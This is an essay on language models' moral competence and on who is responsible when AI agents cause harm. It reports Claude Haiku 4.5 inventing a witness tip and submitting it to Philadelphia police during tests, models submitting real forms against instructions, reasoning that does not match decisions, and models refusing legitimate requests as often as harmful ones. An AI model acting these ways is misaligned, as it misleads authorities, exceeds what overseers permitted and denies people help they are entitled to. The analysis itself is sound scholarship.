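A competent judge ignores details that don't matter. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short stories or pictures to moral questions to test whether language models do the same. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The moral question followed, often introduced by "Later". Some questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run accident.

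After unpleasant stories, the models usually became less likely to choose the action that followed moral rules. The largest effect was on LLaMA 3.2 3B. In cases with an obvious answer, its probability of choosing that action was on average over 30 per cent lower than without a story.

This figure is the result for one small model from 2024, though people often quote it as if it applied to language models in general. Every kind of story, including the pleasant ones, made that model behave worse, so much of the drop may have come from adding text of any kind. The largest drop relative to a neutral story was a little over 10 per cent. Two of the other models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, were also small. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, showed no significant shift from its baseline in most of the tests.

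Shaw and colleagues cite older experiments in which people were more helpful near pleasant smells and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though their own study didn't test people. Critics dispute how sound such experiments are. If the findings are right, irrelevant details sway humans too, and humans are moral agents, so being swayed by such details doesn't separate models from moral agents.

How the details affect a model may still matter. When Qwen3 4B reasoned before answering, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. In one case, after reading about a messy roommate, it reasoned that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and that this might influence the decision. It seems to have been predicting what someone in that position would probably do, rather than working out what they should do. The stories addressed the reader as "you", so the model may have treated the task as continuing a story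 about a character. But an agent that answers "What should I do?" by predicting what a person in a bad mood would do isn't responding to moral reasons, even if the action it predicts is often good.

Other studies found that models' judgements shift for bad reasons. Zhu and Lazar cite Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who reported in 2025 that models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which tested older models on dilemmas about driverless cars, found that very subtle changes to the labels in a question could alter which values a model seemed to prefer.

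Stability isn't enough either. A model that always gave the same answer would never be distracted by irrelevant details, but a competent judge also has to change her mind when something relevant changes. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey from Lazar's research group, describes a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues of 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models chose truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time, and their preferences stayed rigid even when the researchers specified bad consequences. A model isn't weighing the consequences if they can never count against telling the truth, though some people would call this rigidity integrity.

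### Noticing what matters

Test dilemmas usually include only the facts someone has already decided are worth mentioning, and leave out most of what a person would see in real life. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues thought this made the tests too easy, and *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports two experiments they ran to check.

The researchers tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first experiment used 12 published dilemmas. For comparison, 22 people without training in philosophy answered some of the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each dilemma. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers, judging, for example, which one better identified the morally important features and which one better noticed missing information.

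No model did significantly worse than the humans on any measure, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. Its advantage was modest. The estimate implies that judges would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time for identifying what mattered.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new dilemmas and hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. Several models now did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the human answers on this measure in the first experiment. MINT estimates that judges would now prefer Claude's answers only about 41 per cent of the time, if the comparison was again with ordinary people's answers.

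These models are now old, and Lazar, who worked on both experiments, thinks the result no longer holds. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* he describes a much larger test, which appears to be the one in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). His group generated over 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and had models list the morally relevant features of each. The group then embedded the same cases in irrelevant detail or a chat transcript, or added distractions designed to mislead. The models listed much the same features as before. The changes completely disrupted the answers of a very small model with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

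This is good evidence that better models are harder to distract. But the test compares a model's answers with its own earlier answers, not with the right ones. A model that overlooked Mrs Bell's volunteer driver both times would look stable. Lazar accepts that the test may not be sensitive enough to reveal the remaining weaknesses. He also points out that anyone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already noticed most of what matters. The hospital agent gets its facts from a tidy record, but a nurse may see that a patient who says she's fine is gripping the arms of her chair.

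### Knowing and doing

A model could identify moral reasons and still not act on them. Similarly, many psychopaths seem to know which acts are wrong but commit them anyway. Lazar calls identifying moral reasons analytical competence and acting on them practical competence, and admits that his group has worked mainly on the first.

MINT reports that Nunes and colleagues (2024) found a gap between models' general principles and their particular judgements. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract values and another about specific cases. The models' answers to the first explained between 1 and 10 per cent of the variation in their answers to the second, compared with between 17 and 38 per cent among people.

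Research on what Lazar calls "blind refusal" comes closer to testing conduct. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali looked for online requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. They built a set of similar requests in which helping would harm nobody, and added others that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be obeyed. xAI's Grok was almost as undiscriminating, but it tended to help, often even with harmful requests. Gemini and Claude distinguished between the two kinds of request better, though not perfectly.

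Because it compares good and bad rules, this is a better test of moral reasons than a count of refusals. A model that refuses everything will correctly refuse every harmful request, but only by accident. But the researchers had to decide for themselves which rules were unjust or absurd, and Lazar still wants to know how often people on the forums would have helped.

Models also differ in how easily instructions change their morals. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas by Benedict Brady. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried out only 24 per cent of requests that involved breaking a moral duty, such as the duty not to lie. Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behaviour the most when instructed to give more weight to duties or to outcomes. A company might want a model it can steer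 this way, but if one sentence in the instructions can replace the values a model acts on, those values may be those of whoever wrote the instructions rather than the model's own.

### Stated reasons

Korsgaard's criterion of normative self-government requires that an agent's own judgement that it ought to act moves it to act. We can read what a model writes about what it ought to do, but we also need to know whether that judgement produces the action. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer.

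A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, came to this conclusion. The models that rationalised altered decisions in the experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues fit it too, though the experiments on GPT-OSS 20B pointed the other way. Users also often can't read the reasoning itself. Chiu and colleagues note that for models such as OpenAI's GPT series, users tend to see a generated summary.

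Those experiments weren't about moral reasons in particular. The closest to a moral test is a 2025 study by Samway and colleagues, which MINT describes. It tested over 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whom a runaway trolley will hit. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and more to consequences when they explained a verdict afterwards. This looks like rationalisation, but reasoning first may change how a model reaches its verdict, in which case both sets of reasons could be accurate.

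People also give reasons that didn't move them, and they can still act well. Huckleberry Finn is mistaken about what he ought to do, but on Arpaly's view he is moved by concern for Jim. Similarly, a model's explanation could be wrong even though a patient's need affected its decision. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore a weak objection to the claim that models respond to moral considerations. Responding to such considerations is closer to what Rowlands requires of a moral subject, although he thinks moral subjects do so through emotions.

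If the hospital agent writes "I ought to ask a member of staff first" only after something else has settled what it will do, it is describing its conduct rather than governing it, which is a serious objection on Korsgaard's view. Researchers could test this by letting the agent reach that conclusion and then secretly changing it to "I ought to cancel now". If the agent asked staff anyway, the written judgement would seem to have had no effect. But if it cancelled at once, that wouldn't show self-government either, because it might act on any sentence put there. The best result would be if the agent noticed that the new conclusion didn't follow from its reasons and reconsidered.

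An agent that passed would have one of the abilities Korsgaard describes, at least in that situation. She would still want to know whether "ought" meant anything more to it than "the developers would give this a high score". Training may also change how much a model's reasoning affects its actions. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan call written reasoning a window into how an AI thinks and urge people to preserve it, which suggests that it could be lost.

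### What Anthropic wants from Claude

Some developers say they want their models to have good values. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude that describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. According to The Decoder, the constitution says Claude's standards of honesty should be "substantially higher" than those in typical accounts of human ethics. Lazar thinks Anthropic relies on open-ended moral reasoning to shape its models, while OpenAI's approach is more like a legal code.

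A constitution is evidence of what a company intends, so the model's behaviour has to be checked separately. In Philosophy Bench, Claude often refused a task when it would otherwise have had to lie, which fits the stated aim, but the benchmark doesn't show why it refused. In a study that IBM describes, Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 conversations and found that Claude usually supported the values its users expressed, often in the same words, and strongly resisted requests in about 3 per cent of cases. This could mean that most users wanted reasonable things, or that Claude tends to agree with whoever it is talking to.

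Claude's honesty could be real even though Anthropic trained it. Parents also teach their children to be honest, sometimes with rewards. The better question is whether the honesty depends on the reasons for being honest. Suppose a man asks Claude to tell his wife that he is working late, when he is preparing her surprise party. Most people would tell this lie. Claude might refuse because a system that talks to millions of people should be especially careful about what it tells them. If that were its reason, it should still be willing to help him choose the cake and hide the presents, because neither involves Claude telling her anything.

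## Whether a machine can be held responsible

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a made-up witness tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near a street that the page mentioned, and asked the police to get in touch. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out.

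The tip did little harm, because the website's email system treated it as spam and no detective saw it. People who ask who was responsible for it could mean three things. They might want to know what caused it, which was the model, since it wrote and submitted the tip. They might want to know who is answerable for it, meaning who can reasonably be asked for reasons and is able to give them. Or they might want to know who is blameworthy, meaning whom it would be fitting to hold it against. A driver who hits a parked car while swerving to avoid a child is answerable to the car's owner, but few owners would blame him once he explained what happened.

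### Who knew what, and who had control

The model had read at least some of the page, since it used the street name. But PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* points out that the page described no suspect, so there was no description for anyone to match. The model also left the name and contact boxes blank, although ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes it as writing "Please contact me". It seems to have been producing text typical of such forms, not trying to mislead detectives. Anthropic interpreted the transcript similarly, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, but said that its view might change with further analysis.

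Nobody outside the company can tell whether anything in the model represented the possibility that real police officers would read the tip. If nothing did, the model was in a similar position to John, who started a treadmill because he mistook its button for a light switch.

Anthropic's staff didn't know about the tip either until 28 September. But they knew they were sending a model to act on live webpages that nobody had checked. They had also thought about what might go wrong, because they had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. They hadn't told it not to submit forms, though forms are among the most common things on the web and some go to hospitals, tax offices and the police. Their ignorance of this tip is therefore a weak excuse, much as John's would be if he had ignored a warning sign above the button.

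They also had more control than anyone else, since they could have run the test on copies of webpages or blocked the model from submitting anything. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that, after finding the tip, Anthropic ended the testing process and added another check. The company later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic could have taken these steps before July.

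The police complained to Anthropic that the delay in detecting and reporting the tip was "unacceptable", since the company told them only on 7 October. They also said that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Their statement described the act as the AI system's own, but they made no demands of the system.

Anat Lior, the law professor who wrote the PhillyVoice article, thinks the model lacked common sense, because a human worker told not to log in or buy anything would still know not to send the police an invented eyewitness account. Lior is right about what happened, but the model may have had this knowledge. If asked, Haiku 4.5 would very probably say that it is wrong to give the police false evidence. It apparently failed to notice that this mattered while it was filling in a form.

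### Who can give the reasons

If a detective opened a new conversation with Haiku 4.5 to ask why it wrote the tip, it would have no record of 18 July. She could show it the transcript, and it could suggest a reason, but it would be working from the same evidence as any other reader. A person may also have forgotten a letter she wrote in July, but she can still apologise for it and take more care with the next one. The model might also write a good apology, but nothing it wrote to the detective would affect what it does in other conversations the next day. In the actual case, Anthropic examined the transcript and explained the tip.

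Fenoglio thinks it must be this way, at least under present institutions, because only people can decide what a model's output counts for. The police similarly described tips as leads to assess, not established facts. But a spam filter, not a person, determined what happened to this tip. Automated systems increasingly act on each other's messages, so a false message may do harm before anyone has assessed it. Fenoglio can still hold people accountable in such cases, but it would have to be for setting up the systems, not for accepting the message.

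*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever deploys an AI agent has "strict moral answerability" for what it does. On this view, deployers must answer for the agent's actions even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

Baum and colleagues give the example of the head of a research group whose agent sorts her messages, drafts replies and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she checked every action, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only looked for overall patterns from time to time, she would miss a good deal that matters to her. They therefore think she should mostly supervise the agent before and after it acts. Beforehand, she gives it rules and values and tells it when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises those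 instructions. If the agent reveals a colleague's unpublished results to a journalist, the colleague can demand an explanation from her, and she will have to say more than that her agent did it.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish the immediate reasons for an action from the wider plans and values behind it. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly without taking into account its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, submitting the form with the false tip completed the example task, but presumably nobody at Anthropic wanted a test to interfere with a murder inquiry.

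On their account, things can go wrong in specifying the rules, in translating them into something the agent can use, in the agent's compliance, or in the later inspection. The false tip involved a failure of specification, because the list of forbidden actions had a gap, and of inspection, because nobody noticed for more than two months. It isn't obvious that the model failed to comply. Lior recommends telling agents what they may do as well as what they may not. That would probably have prevented this tip, but it would also make agents less useful, since people often use them for tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance.

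Responsibility is harder to trace when different companies supply the parts of a system. For such cases, Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the Downstream Principle, under which whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. The language model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt, and the software around the model is responsible for acting on the response, because it could have refused. The owner is ultimately responsible for the whole agent.

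The principle is useful because it draws attention to each point where someone or something could have stopped the harm. The police, however, were last in the chain of events. A detective who believed the tip and wasted a week on it might have been careless, but she would hardly have been the main culprit. Burgess is tracing causes, which he separates from whether an outcome is good or bad, so the principle can't settle who is to blame.

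Burgess imagines that people might treat AI agents first as artifacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals. For the comparison with minors to work, an agent would have to learn from being called to account, as children do. At present, that learning mostly happens when its developers retrain it.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harms for which nobody is fairly to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

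1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she could know enough about its behaviour and control it.
2. When a machine keeps learning as it operates, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control its behaviour.
3. The machine itself is not responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harms that such machines cause.

Suppose a lift learns from its passengers' habits how to reduce waiting times. One night it skips calls from the top floor, where a cleaner is having an asthma attack. No programmer wrote a rule to skip the top floor, and the building's owner only bought the lift.

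The problem with the second premise is that people can foresee a kind of harm without being able to predict the particular action that causes it. Nobody could have predicted that Haiku 4.5 would write about that murder, but it was foreseeable that a model filling in forms on random websites would sooner or later send something false to people who might act on it. In Lior's example, agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a certain mistake once in 10,000 tasks, so they make it about 100 times a day. A company in this position knows roughly how many mistakes to expect, though not in which tasks.

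So the false tip is not a good example of a responsibility gap. Other incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are closer to being one. Search Engine Journal describes one in which staff had asked Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of a form. The model submitted the form by mistake several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another incident, an unreleased model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead. The staff had taken a sensible precaution in these cases. They are still answerable on Baum and colleagues' view, but it is less clear how much blame they deserve.

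It isn't always bad if nobody is to blame. When a well-maintained tyre bursts and someone is hurt, people can accept that it was an accident, but they are less willing to accept that the injured person should bear the cost. Much of Lior's worry is that victims will struggle to get compensation because nobody clearly controlled the agent. Legislatures can deal with that by making companies pay whether or not they were at fault, as many already do for defective products.

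Letting a company escape blame because it couldn't predict its own system would also give it less reason to make the system predictable. Strict answerability avoids this, because the company has to explain why it released a system it understood so poorly.

### Punishing a machine

Robert Sparrow gave another argument that machines can't fill the responsibility gap themselves. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, or to blame the officer who sent it out if it really chooses its own targets. He thinks we can't hold the aircraft responsible either, because we would have to be able to punish it, and only something that can suffer can be punished. He concluded that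 using such weapons would be unethical, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

People often blame each other without wanting anyone to suffer. If a colleague forgets to pass on an urgent message, we might ask her to explain, expect an apology and rely on her less in future. These responses make sense only if she can understand the complaint and change what she does, but it isn't obvious that she must also be able to feel pain. This reply is less persuasive when the wrong is a massacre. The soldiers' families probably wouldn't think an apology and a software update were enough. John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone who deserves it but can't find anyone who does.

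Developers can retrain a model after it has done something wrong. Fortune reports that Anthropic was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Retraining might well work, but it is closer to treatment than to punishment, because it doesn't depend on the model accepting that it did wrong.

It is also unclear what anyone would be punishing. When people punish, they normally assume that the individual they punish did the deed. But Haiku 4.5 can hold many conversations at the same time, and the run that produced the tip ended in July. Retraining the model would produce a different system from the one that wrote the tip, and deleting it would also take away a system that had been helping thousands of people with other things. This problem would remain even if the model could suffer.

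### Companies as responsible agents

People hold companies responsible, although companies feel nothing. Sparrow could reply that this is a loose way of blaming the people who work for them. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that blaming a company is sometimes more than that, because a group can reach decisions that most of its members reject.

Suppose three directors have to decide whether to release a product, and agree to release it only if it is both safe and legal:

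| Director | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board goes by its majority views about safety and legality, it will release the product, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If someone is hurt, Ben and Carla can each point out that they opposed the release. On List and Pettit's view, the board itself can be responsible. Their conditions don't include having feelings. The board needs to face a morally significant choice, be able to make a judgement about it, and have control over what it does.

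In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List suggests that an AI system could qualify as a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or an arrangement exists to transfer liability.

The comparison with companies is a good reason to think that something without feelings can be held responsible in some sense. But a company, unlike a language model, has members who can read a complaint, feel ashamed and change how things are done. When a court fines the company, shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs. A legislature could require a language model to have a fund for paying damages, but the money would come from the model's owner, and losing it might not change how the model behaved.

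List could say that a machine might be built to respond to penalties as a well-run company does. That seems possible, but Haiku 4.5 was not such a machine. Anthropic, a group agent, met the police, explained the tip and changed its procedures, which the model that caused the problem could not have done.

### A definition that a machine could apply

A machine doesn't need to be open to blame in order to use the idea of responsibility when it makes decisions. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a mathematical definition for this purpose, on which an agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

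- control: the agent had control over its action. Beckers treats an AI system as having control whenever its program is running correctly.
- causation: the action caused the outcome.
- knowledge: the agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility by doing something else.

The knowledge condition mentions responsibility, which is what Beckers is trying to define. He removes the circle by using the probabilities that the agent itself assigns before it acts. If *a* is the action and *O* is the outcome, the condition holds when there was some alternative *a′* for which either of these is true:

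1. Pr(*O* | *a*) > Pr(*O* | *a′*)
2. Pr(*O* | *a*) = Pr(*O* | *a′*), and Pr(*a* causes *O*) > Pr(*a′* causes *O*)

The first line covers an agent that could have made the outcome less likely. The second covers cases such as a firing squad of ten, in which each soldier is sure that the prisoner will die even if he refuses to shoot. A soldier's refusal wouldn't make the death less likely, but it would make him less likely to be a cause of it, so he is responsible if he shoots.

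Roughly, an action causes an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is enough to produce the outcome, or if it leads to the outcome through a chain of such steps. Beckers adds that there must be an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome by the same route. Suppose two assassins fire at a man, and the first bullet makes him collapse, so the second misses. The second assassin didn't cause the death and isn't responsible for it, though firing was still blameworthy.

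Beckers tests the knowledge condition with an example in which a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin controls one switch and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an accomplice will turn on the other.

| The assassin's options | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn his switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave his switch off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

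The last column depends on how the detonator is wired. One detonator works whenever the accomplice's switch is on, whatever the assassin does, so the assassin causes the explosion by turning on his own switch only if the accomplice does nothing. Another detonator works only when the accomplice's switch is on and the assassin's is off. With that detonator, if the accomplice acts and the assassin leaves his switch off, leaving it off counts as one of the causes.

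The assassin turns his switch on, the accomplice does nothing, and the bomb explodes. An earlier definition, by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, asks only whether he minimised the probability of *causing* the explosion. He did, since 0.4 is less than 0.6, so it excuses him. Beckers first compares the probabilities of the explosion itself. Since 1 is greater than 0.6, the assassin is responsible. Beckers also measures degrees of responsibility, and here the degree is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. (The full formula can add something for an increased probability of being a cause, but in this case that probability went down.)

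Suppose the hospital agent is certain that Mrs Bell will lose her slot if it cancels, and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she will lose it if it asks a member of staff. By the same definition, if it cancels, it is responsible for her losing the slot, to a degree of at least 0.3. This calculation doesn't include the man with chest pain. Beckers regards responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was, whether it prevented something worse, and what drawbacks the alternatives would have had.

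Whether the model was responsible for the false tip depends on what probabilities it assigned. If it believed the form was real, it was certain that submitting it would put a false report in police records and that closing the page would not, so it was responsible. If it had no idea that anyone would receive the form, it wasn't. Beckers introduces the knowledge condition in terms of what the agent *should* have been able to foresee, but the formula uses only what the agent believed. A system that never considered its effects on other people would therefore never be responsible for harming them. To cover negligence, the definition would need to say which beliefs an agent ought to have had.

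The control condition is also very easy to meet. A chess program that estimates its chances of winning would be responsible for its opponent's defeat. Beckers deliberately requires very little agency so that the definition fits current systems. An engineer could use the definition to build a machine that avoids causing harm, but meeting it doesn't make a machine a suitable target for blame.

### How should people treat machines?

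In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe propose asking how far human practices should include machines, rather than whether machines are moral agents. For example, a hospital could let an artificial agent manage bookings and correct its mistakes without letting it take the blame for a patient's death. Each of these decisions would need its own justification.

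This would help a hospital make decisions now. But whether it makes sense to blame a machine depends partly on whether the machine can understand blame, so the old question about machines' abilities remains. Behdadi and Munthe could answer that the question is now more manageable, because different practices require different abilities.

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel focus even less on what machines are like inside. Coeckelbergh argues that moral standing depends on relationships and on how others appear to us within them. Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that we must respond to others before we know what they are. Both mainly ask whether people could owe something to machines, so their arguments bear more directly on moral patients than on moral agents.

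Those who think moral standing depends only on how people relate to each other are right that people don't check whether a stranger is conscious before treating her as a person. But their view makes it hard to explain why slave owners, who treated people as property, were mistaken about what those people were owed. Companies can also design how people relate to a chatbot. If a company gives its chatbot a friendly name and has it apologise readily, people may blame it when something goes wrong, whatever is going on inside it.

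Coeckelbergh's work on responsibility is less open to this objection. In a 2020 paper on explainable AI, he assumes that only humans can be responsible and focuses on the people they owe an explanation. In Philadelphia, those people might include the murdered person's family, who could reasonably want to know why a company's software had invented a witness.

Critics worry that treating machines as responsible would let their makers escape blame. A similar issue arose in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it wrongly told him that he could apply after travelling. The airline refused his claim. A Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, which would have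 left Moffatt with a claim against a chatbot that had no money, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

People can blame a machine without blaming its maker any less. But investigators have limited time and claimants can afford only so many lawsuits, so companies would still have an incentive to direct complaints towards their software.

The opposite mistake is to blame whichever person was closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. If the hospital required a receptionist to approve two hundred of the agent's cancellations an hour, she would be the obvious person to blame for Mrs Bell's missed scan, but the managers who designed her job would deserve more blame.

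### The Catholic Church and the law

*Antiqua et nova*, a document on AI that the Vatican published in January 2025, holds that only humans, not machines, are truly moral agents, because only humans exercise freedom in their decisions and accept the consequences. It places responsibility on the people who develop, manage and use AI.

Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to a Catholic World News report from that month. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. The warning about personhood concerns the effects of granting that status, so someone who thinks machines could one day be moral agents might still agree with it.

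Legal personhood is different from moral agency. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River, though nobody thinks the river can act on an understanding of right and wrong. A legislature could therefore make an AI system a legal person without considering it a moral agent, or refuse to do so even if it were one.

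So far, lawmakers have mostly refused to treat machines as legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission didn't take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems, not on the systems themselves. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

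A California law that took effect in January 2026 addresses the responsibility gap more directly. A company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used may not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it.
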